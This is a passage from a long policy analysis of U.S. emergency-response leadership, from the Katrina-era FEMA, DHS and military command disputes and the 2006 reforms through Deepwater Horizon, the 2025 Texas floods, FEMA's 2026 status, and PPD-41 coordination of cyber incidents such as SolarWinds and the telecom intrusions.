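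| Date | National Guard | Active duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 30 | 8,573 | 1,000 |
| September 1 | 13,113 | 3,000 |
| September 3 | 22,624 | 4,631 |
| September 4 | 30,188 | 10,952 |
| September 9 | 50,116 | 21,408 |

A state that wanted active-duty help was supposed to ask the Federal Coordinating Officer, who would ask a Pentagon liaison officer. The request then went through the task force and Northern Command to the Secretary of Defense's office and the Joint Staff, and officials checked it at each stage. Honoré ignored much of this and took requests directly from parishes. Lokey praised him for "doing what had to be done to get things moving," but also said people asked everybody for everything, which caused both duplication and gaps.

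FEMA formally remained the lead agency, but the Pentagon could survey the damage and set priorities faster. Pentagon staff therefore drafted the requests that FEMA was supposed to make, and FEMA copied them out and sent them back. Paul McHale, the assistant secretary of defense for homeland defense, described this arrangement. The Pentagon maintained that it never refused a FEMA request. FEMA officials replied that the Pentagon had turned down some missions in informal talks, and that FEMA then did not submit requests for them.

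The White House wanted one commander for both the active-duty troops and the Louisiana National Guard. On September 1, Bush agreed with Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, that the Guard was responding effectively, and decided not to federalize it. *A Failure of Initiative* describes the compromise he then offered Blanco. She would appoint Honoré an officer in the Louisiana Guard, and he would answer to Bush for the active-duty troops and to Blanco for the Guard, an arrangement now called dual-status command. Blanco declined in a letter on September 3.

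The federal government argued that one headquarters could track all the troops and assign them without duplication. The White House's review supported this. It found that Guard and active-duty units often did not know what resources were available or what the other force was doing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Reports Lessons From Katrina*.

There were also good reasons for a governor to refuse. The Guard was providing most of the troops, knew the area better and had just received the president's approval. Blanco would have handed daily control of her forces to an officer who also took orders from Washington, at a time when federal and state officials were blaming each other. The compromise would not have created true unity of command either, because Honoré would have had two superiors who might disagree. A common objection to federal control was that it could stop Guard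 troops from policing the city. That objection applied more to taking the Guard into federal service than to Bush's final offer, which left the Guard under the governor.

House investigators concluded that Blanco's rejection of a single command had delayed the active-duty troops. The troop numbers do not fit this conclusion well, because the number of active-duty troops more than doubled on the day after her letter, and the worst shortages had come earlier in the week. The discussions before September 3 may still have held up some deployments. The White House's papers could help settle the question, but Lieberman and colleagues say the committee asked for everything on the deployment and received mainly situation reports.

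In the Heritage Foundation paper *Military Support to Civilian Authorities*, Kochems (2005) disputes that the military was late. She compared Katrina with similar disasters and found that troops arrived at least as fast as usual. That is a fair defense of the officers who carried out the deployment, but the usual speed was too slow for a flooded city whose emergency services had collapsed.

### Communications, staff and training

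Poor information delayed some decisions before anyone could dispute them. At 1:51 p.m. on August 29, the Coast Guard emailed DHS's operations center that a levee in New Orleans had breached. At 6 p.m. the center reported that, according to preliminary information, the levees had held. Marty Bahamonde, a FEMA press officer, flew over the city that evening and saw the breach, but White House officials did not consider it confirmed until about 6:30 the next morning.

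Ken Rapuano, a White House homeland security adviser, said earlier confirmation of the levee breaches would have changed nothing because rescues were already under way, but this overlooks the need for buses to evacuate the city. Floodwater that spills over a levee stops rising when the storm passes, but water keeps coming through a breach, so everyone would have to leave. No federal official ordered buses for the evacuation until Parr did so on Tuesday, and large numbers did not arrive until Thursday. A clearer division of roles between the PFO and the FCO would not have brought them sooner unless someone had recognized the need.

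The storm had also destroyed most of the communications officials needed to give orders. Lokey, in Baton Rouge, could not speak directly to Parr in New Orleans. The parishes joined a conference call with the state on the morning of landfall and could not hold another until September 9. Many local emergency centers had flooded, which mattered because American disaster plans assume that local officials will run most of the response. Carwile observed that it is hard to build a response from the bottom up when there is no local level to build on.

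The state and federal governments were both short of trained people. Louisiana's emergency agency had fewer than 50 staff, so it could put only about 20 on each 12-hour shift. About half of FEMA's 25-member national response team had reached Baton Rouge before landfall, and FEMA later estimated that the team had only a quarter of the staff it needed. Louisiana brought in a consultant to teach its emergency staff the standard command system on August 30 and 31, while New Orleans was flooding. One general read the National Response Plan while traveling to join Honoré's task force.

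These problems probably explain more of the delay in the first two days than the command disputes do, and they also made the disputes worse. Landreneau might have learned of Parr's plan sooner if the phones had worked, and officials who had practiced together might have settled who ran the Superdome before anyone sheltered there.

Mississippi is a partial comparison. It had the same national plan, the same two federal posts and severe damage to its communications, but it had no flooded city to evacuate after the storm. Carwile and Robert Latham, the state's emergency director, said they had a working unified command after two or three days of chaos. They credited earlier training and their close relationship. Latham said that from the Saturday before the storm, neither of them made a decision without the other knowing. In Louisiana, federal and state leaders did not agree on joint priorities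 until September 11.

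## Whether the reforms after Katrina settled who leads

After Katrina, most investigators agreed that FEMA had been too weak, but members of Congress disagreed about where it belonged. One bill, H.R. 5316, would have made it an independent agency again, the Congressional Research Service noted in 2006. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which became law on October 4, 2006, instead left FEMA inside DHS and tried to protect it from the DHS Secretary.

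### What the 2006 Act changed

The Secretary had broad power to reorganize DHS. In October 2005, a month after the flood, Secretary Michael Chertoff used it to put preparedness work under a separate directorate, so that one office planned for disasters and FEMA responded to them. The Act returned most of that work to FEMA and exempted the agency from the Secretary's reorganization power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina*, the Act also barred the Secretary from substantially reducing FEMA's authorities, responsibilities or functions, or its capability to perform them.

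FEMA's head, now called the administrator, rose to the pay level of a deputy secretary and reports directly to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Under the U.S. Code, the administrator is the "principal advisor" on emergency management to the president, the Homeland Security Council and the Secretary. The president may give the administrator a Cabinet seat during a disaster. The administrator may make recommendations to Congress after informing the Secretary. Congress required the president to choose someone with knowledge of emergency management and homeland security and at least five years of executive experience.

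This gives the administrator a channel to the president, but only for advice. Michael Brown's calls to the White House during Katrina would now have a firmer legal basis, but the president would still have to decide to order the buses a city needed. The administrator also still works for the Secretary.

Two changes to the Stafford Act dealt with more specific failures. After a declaration, the president can now send urgent federal help without a specific request from the state. He can also appoint one Federal Coordinating Officer (FCO) for a disaster that covers several states, an arrangement the administration had to improvise for Thad Allen in 2005.

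Congress did not change HSPD-5, the presidential directive that makes the Secretary of Homeland Security the principal federal official for domestic incidents. The clause on the FEMA administrator's Cabinet membership also leaves the Secretary's authority intact. By statute, the administrator manages the federal response to major disasters and terrorist attacks, while the directive tells the Secretary to coordinate it. These roles are compatible if the Secretary lets the administrator manage the response. If the Secretary does not, the administrator can complain to the president or Congress but cannot overrule the Secretary.

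### The end of the Principal Federal Official

The 2006 Act kept the position of Principal Federal Official (PFO). The U.S. Code's *National Integration Center* section bars a PFO, "or the successor thereto", from directing or replacing the command structure at the scene, and from having directive authority over the FCO, the senior federal law enforcement official or any other federal or state official. In 2016 Congress applied the same limits to the directors of DHS joint task forces.

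The PFO had no directive authority under the old plan either. According to a critique that DomPrep published after Katrina, the trouble was that politicians and the public expected more of the person holding the title than this limited role allowed. Writing the limit into law stopped a future Secretary from removing it by revising a plan, but it did nothing about the misleading title.

Congress restricted the PFO post through spending riders, which are conditions attached to the annual laws that fund an agency. Starting with the 2008 budget, it barred DHS from paying for any PFO in a disaster or emergency declared under the Stafford Act. A later version allowed the post only if its holder had no operational functions, including coordinating operations, which left little for a PFO to do. The riders lapsed unless Congress renewed them, and they did not cover incidents without a Stafford Act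 declaration.

DHS replaced the National Response Plan with the much shorter National Response Framework in January 2008. The framework dropped the "Incident of National Significance" label that had confused Chertoff's office, and it was always in effect, so nobody had to activate it. It gave leadership of the joint field office to a Unified Coordination Group of senior federal and state officials, each of whom kept their own authority. It still allowed the Secretary to name a PFO for a catastrophic or unusually complex incident, although the rider had just cut off the money for one in most such cases.

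The framework also kept the states in the lead. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Primer on Responding to Major Disasters and Emergencies* (2018) describes federal aid as a supplement that arrives "only if requested and approved". Since 2006 the president has had the power, after a declaration, to act faster than this process allows, but officials still plan mainly around requests from governors.

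### One officer, two chains of command

Congress first tried to settle the dispute over troops in the president's favor. In the fall of 2006, it passed a defense law that widened his power to use the armed forces, including the National Guard, without a governor's consent to restore order after a disaster. The governors objected, and Congress repealed the change in January 2008.

The compromise was dual-status command, which Governor Kathleen Blanco had refused in 2005. Officers had already used it at planned events, including the political conventions of 2004. In a defense law signed on December 31, 2011, Congress said it should be the "usual and customary" arrangement when active-duty and Guard troops help civilian authorities at the same time. It works as follows:

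1. Before a disaster, each state identifies Guard officers for the role, and Northern Command trains them.
2. When a disaster approaches or strikes, the governor and the Secretary of Defense, acting for the president, agree to appoint one of them.
3. The officer goes on federal active duty but keeps his or her state commission. An active-duty officer can also accept a state commission, although this is less common.
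4. The governor's orders reach the Guard troops through this officer. The president's orders pass through the Secretary of Defense and Northern Command to the same officer, who passes them to the active-duty troops.
5. The officer gives each force separate orders, usually with a separate deputy and staff for each, and normally leaves any police work to the Guard.
6. If the governor and the president give conflicting orders, the officer refers the conflict to both sides and has no power to choose between them.

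Dual-status command therefore provides unity of effort by putting both sets of instructions in front of one person.

Hurricane Sandy, which came ashore in New Jersey on October 29, 2012, was the first large test of dual-status commanders in a disaster. They served in New York and NewJersey, among other states. The governors and the Pentagon had agreed on the arrangement beforehand, so they didn't have to negotiate it during the emergency, as Blanco and the White House had after Katrina.

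The reviews found that problems now arose where each commander's authority ended. GAO reported in 2013 that the Pentagon had not settled how to command federal troops working in several states at once, and that this had caused confusion during Sandy. A governor can share command only of his or her own state's Guard, so a dual-status commander in New York had no authority over a unit in a neighboring state. In a 2015 Army War College study of the New York response, Ryan Burke and Sue McNeil described Marines who came ashore from Navy ships to help but were not under the dual-status commander. The Marines were useful, but the officer who was supposed to know what all the troops were doing did not control some of them.

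### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers. BP's well below the rig leaked oil for 87 days. The reforms did little to determine who led the response, because the government did not treat the spill as a Stafford Act disaster.

President Carter declared an emergency over chemical waste at Love Canal, New York, in 1978, and another in 1980 when thousands of Cuban refugees arrived in Florida. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), these decisions caused considerable controversy over whether disaster law should cover events that were not natural. In 1988 Congress limited "major disasters" to natural catastrophes and to fires, floods and explosions of any cause, but kept a broader definition of "emergencies". A separate law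 covered oil spills and made the polluter pay.

The Clean Water Act, as Congress amended it after the 1989 Exxon Valdez spill, has federal officials direct the cleanup of any spill that seriously threatens public health or welfare, including the work of states and private companies. The federal government lacked that power in a hurricane. A Coast Guard officer acts as the federal on-scene coordinator. For a "spill of national significance", the government can add a National Incident Commander to coordinate resources nationally and deal with the public and senior politicians. DHS Secretary Janet Napolitano gave the Deepwater Horizon spill that status on April 29, 2010, and Coast Guard Admiral Thad Allen became the commander within days.

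Allen had a clearer legal position than in New Orleans, but he still had disputes with Louisiana. The presidential commission on the spill wrote in 2011 that Governor Bobby Jindal's staff had reportedly spent days working out whether the Stafford Act or the oil spill plan applied. State and parish officials were used to hurricanes, in which they set priorities and the federal government paid for much of the work. Now they had to take their requests to a Coast Guard officer who was working beside the company that had caused the spill. The Coast Guard eventually sent a liaison officer to each affected parish president.

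The most expensive argument was over the long sand berms Jindal wanted to build offshore to catch oil. Federal specialists doubted that they would work. Allen approved one section as a trial, but after Louisiana's leaders appealed to President Obama, the government agreed to make BP pay $360 million for six sections. The commission estimated that by the time of its report, the berms had caught no more than about 1,000 of the nearly five million barrels that leaked from the well.

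Directive authority therefore settled who could legally approve the berms, but a governor with access to the president could still influence the decision. The specialists' doubts about the berms were justified, although there is a case for listening to governors, who know their coast and answer to the people living on it.

### The Texas floods of July 2025

Early on July 4, 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas. The floods killed at least 138 people across the state. This was an ordinary Stafford Act disaster, so nobody disputed that FEMA should coordinate federal aid, but people did dispute whether it had been free to do so.

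A few weeks earlier, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had begun requiring her office's approval for any expense above $100,000, a small sum in a disaster. CNN, citing FEMA officials, reported that week that she had not authorized the agency's urban search and rescue teams until July 7, more than 72 hours after the flooding began. Common Dreams' *'Batshit Insane'*, an October 2026 article highly critical of the administration, repeats the claim and adds that call-center contracts had lapsed, leaving thousands of survivors' calls unanswered.

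DHS rejected this account. A spokeswoman said Coast Guard crews, Border Patrol units and FEMA staff had responded within moments of the flooding, and Noem called the reports of delay false. David Richardson, FEMA's acting head, told a House subcommittee that the response was a model for other disasters.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the Coast Guard could have arrived quickly while FEMA's search teams waited for a signature. President Trump signed the disaster declaration on July 6, so only about a day of the 72 hours came after he signed, although FEMA can move teams closer before a declaration. The delay probably caused few deaths, if any, because Texas officials said rescuers found nobody alive after July 4, though it may have slowed the search for bodies.

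There is better evidence that the rule delayed aid to survivors and local governments. It created a backlog of billions of dollars in disaster aid, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate confirms FEMA chief, clears more than 70 other Trump nominees* (2026). Markwayne Mullin, who replaced Noem in March 2026, rescinded the rule.

It is debatable whether the rule was consistent with the 2006 Act. Noem had not abolished any of FEMA's functions or moved them elsewhere, and Congress had not expressly barred a Secretary from checking the agency's spending. But Congress did protect FEMA's capability to perform its functions, and an agency that cannot sign a contract for rescue equipment or telephone operators has arguably lost some of that capability. The rule's defenders could answer that somebody has to guard against waste, and that a Secretary responsible for a department needs some control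 over its money. That argument is stronger for reviewing a long rebuilding contract than a rescue team's deployment.

### FEMA's status at the end of 2026

The administrator's legal protections also did little to keep the post filled. From January 2025 until August 2026, FEMA had only temporary heads without Senate confirmation. The first, Cameron Hamilton, told a House panel in May 2025 that eliminating the agency was not in the public's interest, and the administration fired him the next day. The 2006 Act gives an administrator the right to advise Congress but no protection from dismissal for doing so. Trump later nominated Hamilton for the permanent job, and the Senate confirmed him on August 7, 2026.

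His successor's experience shows how much control DHS headquarters had in the meantime. In the opinion article *Last Chance*, Richardson (2026) writes that in May 2025 headquarters rejected his plan to shrink FEMA because it was ahead of the FEMA Review Council, a panel Trump had set up to recommend reforms. The department could block either Richardson, who wanted a smaller agency, or Hamilton, who wanted to keep FEMA.

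Noem co-chaired the council. In November 2025 its members finished a draft of more than 160 pages, which her office cut to about 20, according to three unnamed people cited in the Associated Press' *Trump administration makes major changes to a report it commissioned*. Several members wanted FEMA to have more independence, and public comments overwhelmingly favored it. CNN's *Trump's FEMA council to recommend dramatic downsizing and overhaul* (2025) reports that Noem opposed moving the agency out of DHS and prevailed, and it describes a December draft that would keep FEMA in DHS and halve its workforce.

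The council released its final report on May 7, 2026. It recommended replacing FEMA with a leaner "transformed agency", using fixed measurements to decide which disasters qualify for federal support, and paying states within 30 days instead of reimbursing them later. Many of these changes need legislation, according to CBS News' *Trump-appointed FEMA Review Council proposes major redesign of federal disaster response role*.

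The FEMA Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Sam Graves and Rick Larsen, would take the agency out of DHS, according to Recamara (2026), in *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog*. A House committee approved it in 2025, but Davidson (2026), in *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill*, reported in mid-July that it had not had a floor vote. Independence would end the DHS Secretary's control over FEMA's spending, but it would not give FEMA's administrator power over the FBI or the Pentagon. FEMA and the Coast Guard would also no longer report to the same secretary.

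So far, the administration has changed FEMA mostly without new laws. Mullin has rehired for some of the positions his predecessor eliminated, after more than 4,300 employees left in the 2025 budget year. Hamilton is pressing states to pay for more of their own recovery. In October 2026 FEMA refused aid to individual survivors of new floods in Texas that July, some of whom lived in places still rebuilding from 2025. The month before, the state's emergency chief had warned legislators that federal money was due to cover all but $37 million of Texas's $1.9 billion emergency response budget for 2027, according to Texas Public Radio's *FEMA won't help Texans after July 2026 floods* (2026).

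### Which disputes the law closed and which it moved

The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006 and later appropriations riders settled the dispute between the Principal Federal Official and the Federal Coordinating Officer (FCO). The FCO coordinates federal aid in a declared disaster, and a representative of the Secretary of Homeland Security who tried to give the FCO orders would be breaking the law. The dispute was worth settling, although it probably caused only a small part of the harm in 2005.

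The dispute between FEMA and DHS has moved from the disaster area to Washington and is now about budgets, contracts and appointments. That makes it harder for the public to see and, in some ways, harder for FEMA to work around. A federal coordinating officer in the field can improvise a meeting place, but has to wait when a contract needs the DHS Secretary's signature.

Dual-status command largely settled how one officer could lead both federal and state troops. Disputes between Washington and the states over federal help now center on the president's declaration. Once he signs one, he can send urgent help without waiting for a detailed request, but a governor has no right to a declaration and may wait weeks for an answer.

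The reforms did least for emergencies outside the Stafford Act. FEMA leads the federal response to declared disasters, but in other incidents the president or the Secretary of Homeland Security has to give it the job, according to the Congressional Research Service. FEMA deployed to eleven such incidents in 2022 and 2023. In these cases it normally has to coordinate other agencies without being able to issue paid mission assignments. Even a Stafford Act declaration may not settle the lead at first if another department has already started work. During COVID-19, for example, FEMA took over the response from the Department of Health and Human Services partway through.

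## How PPD-41 divides the lead in cyber incidents

Cyberattacks rarely lead to a Stafford Act declaration, so the laws Congress passed after Katrina do little to settle who leads the response. The main rules come from the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive -- United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), or PPD-41, which President Obama signed on July 26 of that year. Obama divided the work by function and gave each function its own leader instead of choosing a single lead agency.

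| Function | Lead | Main tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat response | Justice Department, through the FBI | Collect evidence, identify and disrupt the attacker, find other victims |
| Asset response | DHS, now through CISA | Help victims protect and repair their systems, warn others at risk |
| Intelligence support | Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) | Combine and share intelligence, identify what the government does not know |

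The three federal efforts start at the same time. If hackers shut down a hospital chain's computers, FBI agents copy the servers for evidence while CISA's engineers advise on rebuilding them and intelligence analysts look for a foreign government's involvement. The hospital chain manages its own business, patient care and legal risks, and the government normally stays out of that work. When a federal agency's network is attacked, that agency manages its own operations and legal risks.

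Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, said the directive would help answer a question that companies and citizens asked too often after an attack: "who do I call for help?" (MeriTalk, *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*).

The arrangement resembles the old split between crisis management and consequence management, except that PPD-41 has no overall leader at any stage.

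### What counts as significant

The three functions apply to any cyber incident, but only significant ones get formal lead agencies and a special coordinating group. An incident is significant if it is likely to do demonstrable harm to Americans' health, safety, civil liberties or confidence, or to the country's economy, security or foreign relations. Several related incidents can qualify together even if none would alone.

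Officials rate incidents on a six-level scale from the National Cyber Incident Response Plan, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Colonial Pipeline* (2021). DHS wrote the plan on Obama's orders and published it at the end of 2016.

| Level | Expected effect on public safety, security, the economy and similar interests |
| --- | --- |
| 0, baseline | None, or the report is unsubstantiated |
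| 1, low | Unlikely |
| 2, medium | Possible |
| 3, high | Likely and demonstrable |
| 4, severe | Likely and significant |
| 5, emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale essential services, the government's stability or people's lives |

Incidents at level 3 or above count as significant. The rating is a forecast, so agencies that expect different consequences can rate the same incident differently.

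### How a Cyber Unified Coordination Group works

The Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG) is the temporary body in which agencies coordinate their response to a significant incident. Agencies can form one in three ways:

1. One of three White House committees orders it. These are the National Security Council's committee of cabinet secretaries, its committee of their deputies, and the Cyber Response Group, which brings together senior officials from the agencies that deal with cyber incidents.
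2. Two or more agencies that regularly attend the Cyber Response Group ask for it.
3. A significant incident affects an infrastructure company that the Secretary of Homeland Security has identified as one where a cyber incident could cause a regional or national catastrophe. In this case the agencies must form a group.

CISA therefore can't form a UCG by itself, and the victim can't demand one. The three lead agencies normally belong to a UCG. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) also requires the federal department responsible for each affected sector, such as the Treasury for banks, to belong. The group can also include states, companies and foreign governments.

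A UCG cannot give its members orders. Obama wrote that it was meant to produce unity of effort, not to alter any agency's authority or command. Each agency keeps control of its own staff and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise. For example, the FBI might want a utility to leave an infected server running so that agents can watch the intruder, while CISA wants it disconnected. The two agencies can argue in the UCG, then take the dispute to the Cyber Response Group, and from there up to the president. But the utility owns the server and usually makes the decision.

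Federal agencies also keep control of their own networks. If an attack affects several agencies, the White House budget office and the lead agencies give each affected agency a written recommendation on when to restart its systems, and that agency decides.

### SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange

The best evidence of how UCGs perform comes from two that overlapped in early 2021. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) examined both.

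In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by SolarWinds. The company estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received the code but that the Russians broke into fewer than 100. The victims included nine federal agencies. The National Security Council and the responding agencies announced a UCG on December 16, 2020. Its members were CISA, the FBI and ODNI, with support from the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic intelligence and defends military networks.

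The group met daily at first and later a few times a week. White House staff met weekly with the members and received daily reports from ODNI. FBI investigators collected evidence from victims, CISA released a tool for detecting intruders, and the agencies published joint technical warnings.

In March 2021, Microsoft disclosed that hackers were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange, its email server software. About 400,000 customers worldwide were at risk. The US government later attributed the attacks to hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. A UCG with the same government members first met on March 16, and this time about 10 companies joined as formal partners. The companies helped the government see how far the problem had spread and how many servers still needed repairs.

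The agencies took their most forceful steps before either UCG existed. On December 13, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect or power down affected SolarWinds equipment. On March 3, it ordered them to repair or disconnect vulnerable Exchange servers. Both orders were emergency directives, which CISA has the legal power to issue with or without a UCG. All 23 civilian agencies that GAO asked about complied with the main Exchange requirement.

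The White House closed both groups by April 19, 2021. Its *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) cited a large increase in repairs and a fall in the number of victims, and credited the involvement of private companies with speeding up Microsoft's one-click repair tool. Microsoft released that tool on March 15, and GAO dates the group's first meeting to March 16, so any government help with the tool must have come from earlier contacts.

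Closing the groups did not end the work. CISA was still helping several agencies remove the SolarWinds intruders that summer.

### What GAO found

Officials from three of the four government members told GAO that holding one regular meeting improved coordination. They also said that information from companies had helped them establish the scale of the SolarWinds attack and track repairs to Exchange.

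Sharing information was still slow. Law enforcement, intelligence agencies and companies worked under different secrecy rules, and staff often had to pass it on by hand. A senior CISA official said the agency had trouble passing information from law enforcement to other agencies and companies. Much the same had happened with the anthrax powder in 2001, although this time the agencies were already meeting regularly. Both CISA and ODNI officials wanted a shared channel other than email.

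Missing evidence was at least as serious a problem. Investigators use logs, automatic records of network activity, to work out what an intruder did. Some agencies kept logs for 90 or 180 days and others kept none, but the Russians had been inside some networks for months before anyone noticed. Six of the 23 civilian agencies could not collect enough data to determine what had happened on their networks. Eight of the 12 agencies that gave GAO their lessons from the two incidents said gaps in logs or network coverage had prevented a quick response.

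The praise for the groups comes mostly from their members, and nobody compared them with a response under one leader. The failures are better documented, and a dispute over the lead did not cause them. A single leader might have pushed agencies to share faster but could not have recovered logs that nobody had kept. The Office of Management and Budget set logging standards in August 2021. In May 2026, it announced new ones focused on the data most useful for finding and investigating intruders (Federal News Network, *‘Detect, understand, respond’ driving OMB, CISA’s latest cyber efforts*, 2026).

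### The telecommunications intrusions

The White House formed another UCG in October 2024, after hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into American telephone companies. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, took records of many customers' calls and intercepted some communications of people in government and politics. They also reached systems the companies used to carry out court-ordered wiretaps.

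By the end of the year, officials had counted nine affected companies. CISA, the FBI, the NSA and allied governments published advice for the industry that December. Officials said then that they could not predict when the companies would be fully rid of the intruders, so they could not claim a success like the one the White House had announced in April 2021.

This was a harder test of the directive because the companies owned the networks. CISA could order a federal department to unplug a server, but it could only advise a telephone company to do so.

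### Who reviews the response

When a UCG closes, the chair of the Cyber Response Group is supposed to order a review, with a report due within 30 days. White House staff reviewed the SolarWinds response over 60 days but restricted who could read the full results. Several officials told GAO there would be no formal review of the Exchange response.

President Biden had ordered a more independent check in May 2021. He told DHS to create a Cyber Safety Review Board of government and private experts, somewhat like the NTSB. He asked the board to examine SolarWinds first, but it started in 2022 with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software. In April 2024 it published a critical report on Microsoft's security after a different Chinese intrusion.

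The board had begun to study the telecommunications attacks when DHS dismissed its members in January 2025, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. DHS said it wanted to stop the misuse of resources. That may be a fair complaint about some committees, but the dismissals halted an outside inquiry into one of the few incidents serious enough to need a UCG.

### Sector agencies and physical damage

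PPD-41 gives sector agencies a seat in the UCG but not the lead. They mainly coordinate the government's efforts to understand how an incident affects businesses in their sector. That role may be too small if the main harm is a fuel or water shortage. In May 2021, for example, the government formed no UCG for the Colonial Pipeline attack because it affected only one company, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department of Energy led the response.

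If a cyber incident also causes physical damage, the UCG must combine with the lead agency or group handling that damage. The annex does not name a leader for the combined group. After a cyberattack on a dam, for example, FEMA might manage the flood while the FBI and CISA each lead part of the cyber response, and the agencies would have to decide who chairs their joint meetings.

### Incidents with no attacker

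PPD-41's definition of a cyber incident does not require an attacker, and the directive lists malfunction and human error among the risks to networks. But the rest of the system fits accidents less well, because threat response has little purpose without a suspect and the severity scale includes the attacker's observed actions and intended consequences.

The question of which agency leads became practical in November 2026. Within about a week, Microsoft email failed, flights stopped nationwide, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the NSA had outages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told a House committee that these were separate failures linked to maintenance, not a coordinated attack. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said his department was arranging a call with industry, according to The Vanguard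 USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026).

Whether the outages were significant under PPD-41 depends partly on whether they were related. If Clayton was right, officials would have to judge each failure on its own. Senator Mark Warner saw a common cause. He argued that AI was finding flaws so quickly that companies and agencies had to repair many systems at once, which strained those systems. CISA analyst Rob Karas found only slightly more outages than normal that week, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026). His count is a good reason to doubt a hidden campaign, but the number of failures is a poor measure of harm when one of them grounds the country's flights.

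CISA would be the natural leader for an accident of this kind. But the strategy it adopted in October 2026 gives lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. CISA plans to concentrate on the infrastructure whose failure would do the most damage, so it might still respond strongly to a major accident.

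### Companies that refuse help

Companies can decline CISA's help, and under PPD-41 officials generally let the victim decide how to notify the public and other companies. This makes companies more willing to call the government, since they keep control of their systems and are less likely to have the attack reported in the news. It also means CISA may not hear about an attack until the attackers have reached other firms.

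In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring infrastructure companies to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The requirement depends on a CISA rule, which was still under White House review on November 11, 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White* (2026). Until the rule takes effect, reporting to CISA is voluntary for most companies. Even after it does, the law will not require companies to accept help.

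The FBI has stronger tools because it can go to a judge. In April 2021, with a court's permission, it deleted malicious code from hundreds of Exchange servers without first getting the owners' consent. The FBI removed only the intruders' code, so owners still had to repair the flaws that had let the intruders in, or ask for help doing so.

### The National Cyber Director

Congress created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to give the president a principal adviser on cybersecurity. Obama's directive predates the office by five years, so it gives the director no role. Its annex makes the president's cybersecurity coordinator, "or an equivalent successor," the chair of the Cyber Response Group, but the White House abolished the coordinator's job in 2018. Either the National Cyber Director or a senior National Security Council official could plausibly claim to be the successor.

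Sean Cairncross, who became director in 2025, complained that October that "there has been no single coordinating authority" for cyber policy, according to FedTech's *Federal Cyber Leaders Call for Unified, Action-Oriented Defense Against AI-Accelerated Threats* (2025). He lost the job in November 2026, soon after the outages. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* cites a person familiar with the change as saying Trump thought he lacked the right credentials.

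MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation* reports that Clayton is acting National Cyber Director while Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies, awaits confirmation. As Director of National Intelligence, he also heads the office that leads intelligence support in a UCG. He can easily pass information between the two posts. But if the FBI or CISA disagreed with the intelligence agencies, Clayton would be both the White House official best placed to mediate and a party to the dispute.

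### CISA's staff and the rules in late 2026

CISA has much less capacity than when it joined the 2021 groups. It lost about a third of its workforce in 2025, according to TechTarget's *News brief*, and the administration proposed a further $700 million cut to its programs in spring 2026. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) reports that the agency has lost more than 1,000 employees since Trump returned to office. On November 25, the White House said CISA would drop its hiring limits and planned to add 200 "mission-critical" staff and at least 400 others, according to Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026). Six hundred hires would replace at most about 60 percent of the people who left, and the new staff would need time to gain experience.

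The response plan is also out of date. CISA published a draft revision in December 2024 that kept the division by function and set out the main decisions for detecting and responding to an incident. Public comment ended in February 2025, under a new administration that soon shrank the agency. It is unclear whether CISA finished the revision, so the 2016 plan may still be in use.

PPD-41 is probably still in force. A directive normally remains valid after the president who issued it leaves office, and the Biden administration relied on this one as late as 2024. CISA's October 2026 strategy largely reaffirms existing roles, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026). But a president can replace a directive with a classified one, so PPD-41 could have been replaced without public notice. The White House has also announced changes to how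 its security councils coordinate cyber work, which could alter who chairs the Cyber Response Group even if the three lead agencies stay the same.

### Whether someone should own the whole response

There is a good case for dividing the lead by function. FBI agents can get warrants and build a prosecution, and CISA's engineers know how to repair networks. Some companies will also speak more freely to an agency that is not running a criminal investigation. As in the blackout inquiry, everyone can start work before anyone knows whether the cause was a crime, espionage or a mistake.

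With the lead divided, each agency can do its own job well and still leave the victims badly off. The FBI can identify the hackers and CISA can publish sound advice while a telephone company still has intruders in its network. PPD-41 directs responders to balance investigative needs, public safety and a quick return to normal operations. It leaves that judgment to committees unless the president steps in.

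In 2021 the White House partly made up for this. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, followed both responses closely and announced their results. This gave the agencies one senior official pressing them for progress, though she had no statutory power over them. The arrangement worked reasonably well for espionage, where the government had weeks to meet and compare findings. It would be much weaker in an attack that shut down hospitals or power plants within hours, because the agencies might need a decision before the Cyber Response Group could meet. For incidents like that, the president could keep the three functional leads and name one official in advance to settle urgent disputes between them. The president could still reverse that official's decisions.

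## DOE, TSA, CISA and the FBI in the Colonial Pipeline shutdown

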